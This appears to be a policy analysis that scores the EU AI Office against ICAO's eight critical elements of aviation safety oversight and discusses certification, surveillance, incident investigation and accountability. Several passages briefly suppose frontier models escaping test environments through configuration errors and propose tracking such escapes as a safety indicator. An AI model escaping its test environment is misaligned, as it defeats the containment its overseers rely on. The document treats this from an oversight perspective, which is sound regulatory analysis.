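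All questions within a score count equally, so a missing training record lowers a state's score as much as a failure to stop a dangerous airline. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* describes a partial remedy, a separate score for "priority" questions that have a significant impact on operational safety.

ICAO can also send a state a mandatory information request between audits, and an incomplete or late reply can itself lead to a finding. To confirm that a state has corrected a problem, ICAO sends a team or, for matters such as new legislation, reviews the documents at its headquarters.

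### When a state lets an unsafe operator fly

The most serious result of an audit is a "significant safety concern". ICAO raises one when a state lets a company keep using its certificate even though the company doesn't meet the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. ICAO gives the technical details to all its member states and publicly lists the state concerned, which commits to reporting regularly on its progress.

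ICAO can't ground an airline or fine a government, so the pressure to fix safety problems comes mainly from other countries. In a January 2015 audit, Thailand met only 21 of 100 criteria, according to Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand*. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. In June, ICAO announced a significant safety concern because Thailand had not adequately dealt with the problems, and in December the FAA downgraded the country, which barred its airlines from starting new services to the United States. Thailand replaced its aviation department with a new authority and recertified its international airlines. ICAO lifted the concern in October 2017.

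Most deficiencies are less serious, and a lack of money or trained people holds many states back more than unwillingness does. If a state makes no progress, ICAO may monitor it more closely, but may also arrange technical or financial help.

### EASA's inspections of national authorities

National authorities in the EU have a second auditor, EASA. An airline with an Irish certificate can fly throughout the EU, so Italy and Poland depend on the quality of Irish supervision. EASA therefore carries out "standardisation inspections" of the national authorities, using the working methods in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 628/2013* (2013).

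EASA's inspectors interview the authority's staff, read its files and can visit some of the companies it supervises to check its conclusions. The Irish Aviation Authority might have had to explain itself to EASA if it had accepted the Dublin airline's first plan for its unread safety reports, which was to send staff a reminder. An authority must propose corrections for any problems the inspectors find. EASA follows these up and reports to the Commission, which can take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice.

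### What ICAO's audits found

At the end of 2024, the average effective implementation of 159 states was 68.67%, up from 62.47% in 2014. The 2024 figure comes from ICAO's report on 2022 to 2024, but it also reflects earlier audits of states that ICAO didn't visit in those years. Of the eight elements, the lowest averages were for resolving safety issues (57.14%), surveillance (63.07%) and qualified technical staff (63.21%).

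| Critical element | 2014 | 2024 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Law | 73.9% | 78.3% | +4.4 |
| 2. Regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% | +9.1 |
| 3. Institutions and resources | 60.8% | 72.6% | +11.8 |
| 4. Qualified staff | 48.5% | 63.2% | +14.7 |
| 5. Technical guidance | 63.8% | 71.7% | +7.9 |
| 6. Certification | 69.4% | 74.0% | +4.6 |
| 7. Surveillance | 58.6% | 63.1% | +4.5 |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | 55.1% | 57.1% | +2.0 |

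ICAO says that the first five elements cover what a state has to establish, and the last three cover how it puts that into practice. States have improved much more at the first five. In West and Central Africa, the average score was 82.63% for aviation law but only 35.68% for resolving safety issues. A parliament can pass a good law in a year, but an authority needs inspectors, money and political support to make a reluctant airline fix its aircraft.

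When ICAO compared states' latest audits with their previous ones, 50 states' scores had risen, by an average of about 21 points, but 39 had fallen, by about 15. ICAO sees the overall rise as a sign that its audits work. The declines are also a good reason to repeat the audits, since good scores don't always last.

### Do higher scores mean fewer accidents?

The evidence is limited. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* quotes an ICAO report's statement that effective implementation "was shown to correlate with accident rates", but the quotation includes no figures or method. Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because rich countries tend to have newer aircraft, better airports and more experienced crews as well as better-funded authorities. Many small countries also go years without a fatal accident, so chance has a large effect on their accident rates.

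ICAO's latest report instead compares the actual number of fatal accidents worldwide with the number there would have been if the lowest accident rate from 1975 to 1999 had continued while traffic grew. The actual number is well below the projection. But ICAO acknowledges that better technology and other safety measures contributed to the difference, and the comparison doesn't show whether states with higher scores had fewer accidents.

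A high score also doesn't rule out a serious failure. The United States scored well above the world average in ICAO's 2007 audit, and the FAA later certified the 737 MAX without understanding its flight-control software. ICAO's questions can show whether an authority has the means to supervise, but they are a weaker test of whether its engineers will ask the right question about a particular aircraft.

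### The AI Office, element by element

The elements are still a useful checklist for the AI Office, because most of them are things any safety regulator needs. The table shortens ICAO's wording, as amended in November 2026.

| Element | ICAO's test | AI Office | Decisive reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Law | The law lets an authority supervise and enforce, and gives its inspectors access to facilities, staff and records. | Partly met | The AI Act gives the Office deep access to models but no right to enter premises or interview staff. |
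| 2. Regulations | Detailed rules turn the law into standard requirements. | Partly met | The Commission's procedures are binding, but the detailed safety requirements are in a voluntary code. |
| 3. Institutions and resources | The authority has clear safety functions, enough qualified people and enough money. | Partly met | The Office has a clear mandate, but its safety unit had only 38 people in July. |
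| 4. Qualified staff | The state sets minimum qualifications, trains its technical staff regularly and keeps records of the training. | Partly met | The Office hires specialists, but the AI Act sets no training requirements for its evaluators. |
| 5. Technical guidance | Inspectors have up-to-date procedures and tools, and companies have guidance on the rules. | Partly met | Companies have the Code and guidelines, but the Office has published no method for grading a Framework. |
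| 6. Certification | A documented process ensures that companies meet the requirements before they begin. | Not met | A provider can release a model before anyone at the Office has judged its safeguards. |
| 7. Surveillance | The authority continually plans and carries out inspections, audits and monitoring, without waiting for a problem. | Not met | The Office has no published programme of checks, and its most searching questions followed incidents. |
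| 8. Resolution of safety issues | A documented process gets problems fixed on time, tracks progress and leads to enforcement where necessary. | Not yet testable | The Office has not publicly taken any safety problem from discovery to a verified correction. |

The law falls short of ICAO's standard even though the AI Office can demand a model's source code, because ICAO explicitly requires that inspectors also have access to facilities and personnel. A state's aviation law would fall short in the same way if it let inspectors take an engine apart but not talk to the mechanics.

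On regulations, the Code is detailed enough to serve as a rulebook for the companies that signed it. Providers that haven't signed have only the four general duties in Article 55, whereas aviation's detailed rules bind everyone.

On the third element, the AI Office has one advantage over many aviation authorities. It is the only supervisor of these models in the EU, so there is no risk of two agencies each assuming the other is dealing with a problem. However, since 26 November 2026 ICAO has required states to use a method for calculating how many oversight staff they need, which it previously only recommended. The AI Office has published the number of posts it wants but no calculation of the work those staff would do.

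The AI Office's mandate is also mixed, because four of its six units mostly promote or fund AI. The FAA had a duty to promote aviation until Congress removed it in 1996, after the ValuJet crash. ICAO's manual has a narrower rule, which calls for a clear separation where a state both regulates an activity and carries it out, for example by running an airport. The Commission doesn't run a frontier AI company, so the Office doesn't have that conflict now. A similar conflict could arise if the EU funded a European frontier model that the Office had to supervise.

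Surveillance is the hardest of the eight elements to judge. The AI Office receives updated Model Reports, and its August questions covered ordinary safety practices, but neither the law nor any published plan commits it to asking again. The Office may have an internal surveillance programme, which an ICAO auditor would ask to see and which would make this assessment more favourable.

The AI Office could meet much of the surveillance test without new legislation by publishing a schedule of yearly reviews under Article 89. Certification would need new legislation, because the Office cannot make a provider wait for approval.

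An overall percentage would add nothing to these judgements. ICAO's questions concern runways, pilots' licences and air traffic control, and anyone who rewrote them for AI would determine the percentage by choosing how many questions to ask about each element. SM ICG, the group of aviation authorities behind the four-grade scale for an SMS, also publishes a *State Safety Program (SSP) Assessment Tool* (2020) for states to assess themselves. Like EASA, the group is wary of turning the grades into a score.

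### The AI Office does not certify anyone

A defender of the AI Office could object that ICAO's elements assume an authority that issues certificates, whereas EU law makes the provider responsible for releasing its model and the authority steps in afterwards. The EU regulates most toys and many machines in roughly this way. It would be unfair to mark the AI Office down for not doing something the law doesn't require. ICAO itself leaves out questions that don't apply to a country, so perhaps the assessment should omit the whole certification element.

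But ICAO leaves out a question when the activity it covers doesn't exist in the country. A state without aircraft manufacturers, for example, doesn't need rules for certifying aircraft designs. If a state had airlines and decided not to certify them, it would fail the question, even if its parliament had considered the decision carefully. Frontier models are sold throughout the EU, so the activity exists there.

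The objection is right about who is responsible. ICAO audits the whole state, including its legislators, so a failure on certification would be a finding against the EU rather than the 38 people in the safety unit. The lack of a right to enter premises would also be a finding against the EU.

The other seven elements still matter when no certificate is required. EU aviation authorities, for example, audit operators that submit a declaration instead of obtaining a certificate. Later checks matter more when there is no check at entry, because they are the first time anyone outside the company tests whether its safety system works.

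A fairer objection is that the comparison comes early. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers for four months, while states have had more than 25 years of ICAO audits and still average less than 70%. This early stage is a good reason to withhold judgment on the eighth element, but a weaker excuse for the sixth and seventh, because time alone will not produce certification or planned surveillance.

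### The State Safety Programme

The eight elements are the foundation of each country's State Safety Programme (SSP), through which the government also looks for dangers that no single company can see. The programme has the same four components as an airline's SMS.

Suppose five airlines fly to the mountain airport, and each records two or three fast approaches a year but sees no pattern. The national authority combines their reports with data from air traffic control and finds that most of the fast approaches came after the same late instruction to descend. It assesses the risk, asks the controllers to change the procedure and has its inspectors look at these approaches on their next visits to the airlines.

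The government also needs to know whether flying is becoming safer overall. It might set the objective of fewer aircraft running off runways, use the number of fast approaches per 10,000 landings as an indicator, and aim to cut that number by a fifth in three years. If the number doesn't fall, the authority has to find out why its measures failed.

Such indicators and targets have replaced the old "acceptable level of safety performance". ICAO expects authorities and companies to take two to five years to learn to use even these well. Under ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026), states must now set safety objectives, direct their surveillance towards the areas of greatest concern and periodically assess companies' SMSs, all of which were previously only recommended.

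### Who looks at the risks of frontier AI as a whole?

The EU has some of the parts of such a programme for AI. Providers all send their serious-incident reports and Model Reports to the AI Office, which can compare them. If three companies reported that their models had left test environments through the same kind of configuration error, the office would be the first to see the pattern. The scientific panel can also warn it about a risk that affects several models. The four risks that the Code requires providers to assess roughly indicate what the EU worries about most.

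The EU lacks the objectives and indicators. It has not said how much it wants to reduce the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon, and it has no agreed way to measure that risk. Nobody has to add up the risk limits that providers set for themselves, so ten companies could each accept a small risk and together create one that no government would have accepted.

Aviation's experience suggests that the EU shouldn't start by defining an acceptable total, since states struggled to do so even with good accident statistics. It could begin with things the AI Office can count, such as how often models escape from test environments and how many days companies take to report an escape. These numbers would need careful reading, since a rise in recorded escapes could mean that companies were monitoring better.

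An SSP also requires a process for investigating accidents. ICAO's manual calls for an investigation authority independent of the one that supervises airlines, because poor supervision may have contributed to an accident. The US National Transportation Safety Board is separate from the FAA, so it could examine the FAA's part in the collision near Reagan airport. In the EU, the AI Office both supervises AI providers and looks into their incidents. It would have a conflict of interest when investigating whether it had overlooked a warning in a Model Report. The UN's scientific panel studied the OpenAI incident independently, but it can't compel a company to hand over evidence or the AI Office to share its files.

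### Who checks the AI Office?

Several institutions can examine parts of the AI Office's work. The Commission's Internal Audit Service audits its departments, and the Commission sends a yearly report on these audits to the European Parliament, the Council and the European Court of Auditors. The companion document to this year's report, the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), begins with audits of financial processes such as procurement. Such auditors could usefully examine how the AI Office awards contracts for model tests or why its hiring takes so long, but they are less well equipped to judge the quality of a test for biological weapons risk.

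The Court of Auditors is independent of the Commission and can assess performance as well as spending. Its 2024 report on AI was mainly about whether the EU invested enough and coordinated its efforts. The Court could examine enforcement next, but it would probably need outside specialists.

The Parliament can question commissioners, the Ombudsman can investigate complaints, and the courts can overturn a decision if a company challenges it. However, nobody has the same incentive to sue when the AI Office is too lenient as a company has when it is too strict. In aviation, ICAO's audits help to fill that gap, because other countries have an interest in finding out whether a regulator is lax.

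The AI Act requires one review specifically of the AI Office. Article 112, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to evaluate by 2 August 2028 how the Office is functioning and whether it has enough powers and resources, and to report to the Parliament and the Council. Because the Office is part of the Commission, the Commission will be assessing itself.

AI has no international body like ICAO that could review the AI Office's work. In September, 21 national leaders called for a possible international oversight body, but they have not created one. In the meantime, the AI Office could invite experts from the UK AI Security Institute and similar bodies elsewhere to review a sample of its evaluations and check whether they would have reached the same conclusions. ICAO's audit programme began with voluntary assessments and confidential reports, and became compulsory about three years later.
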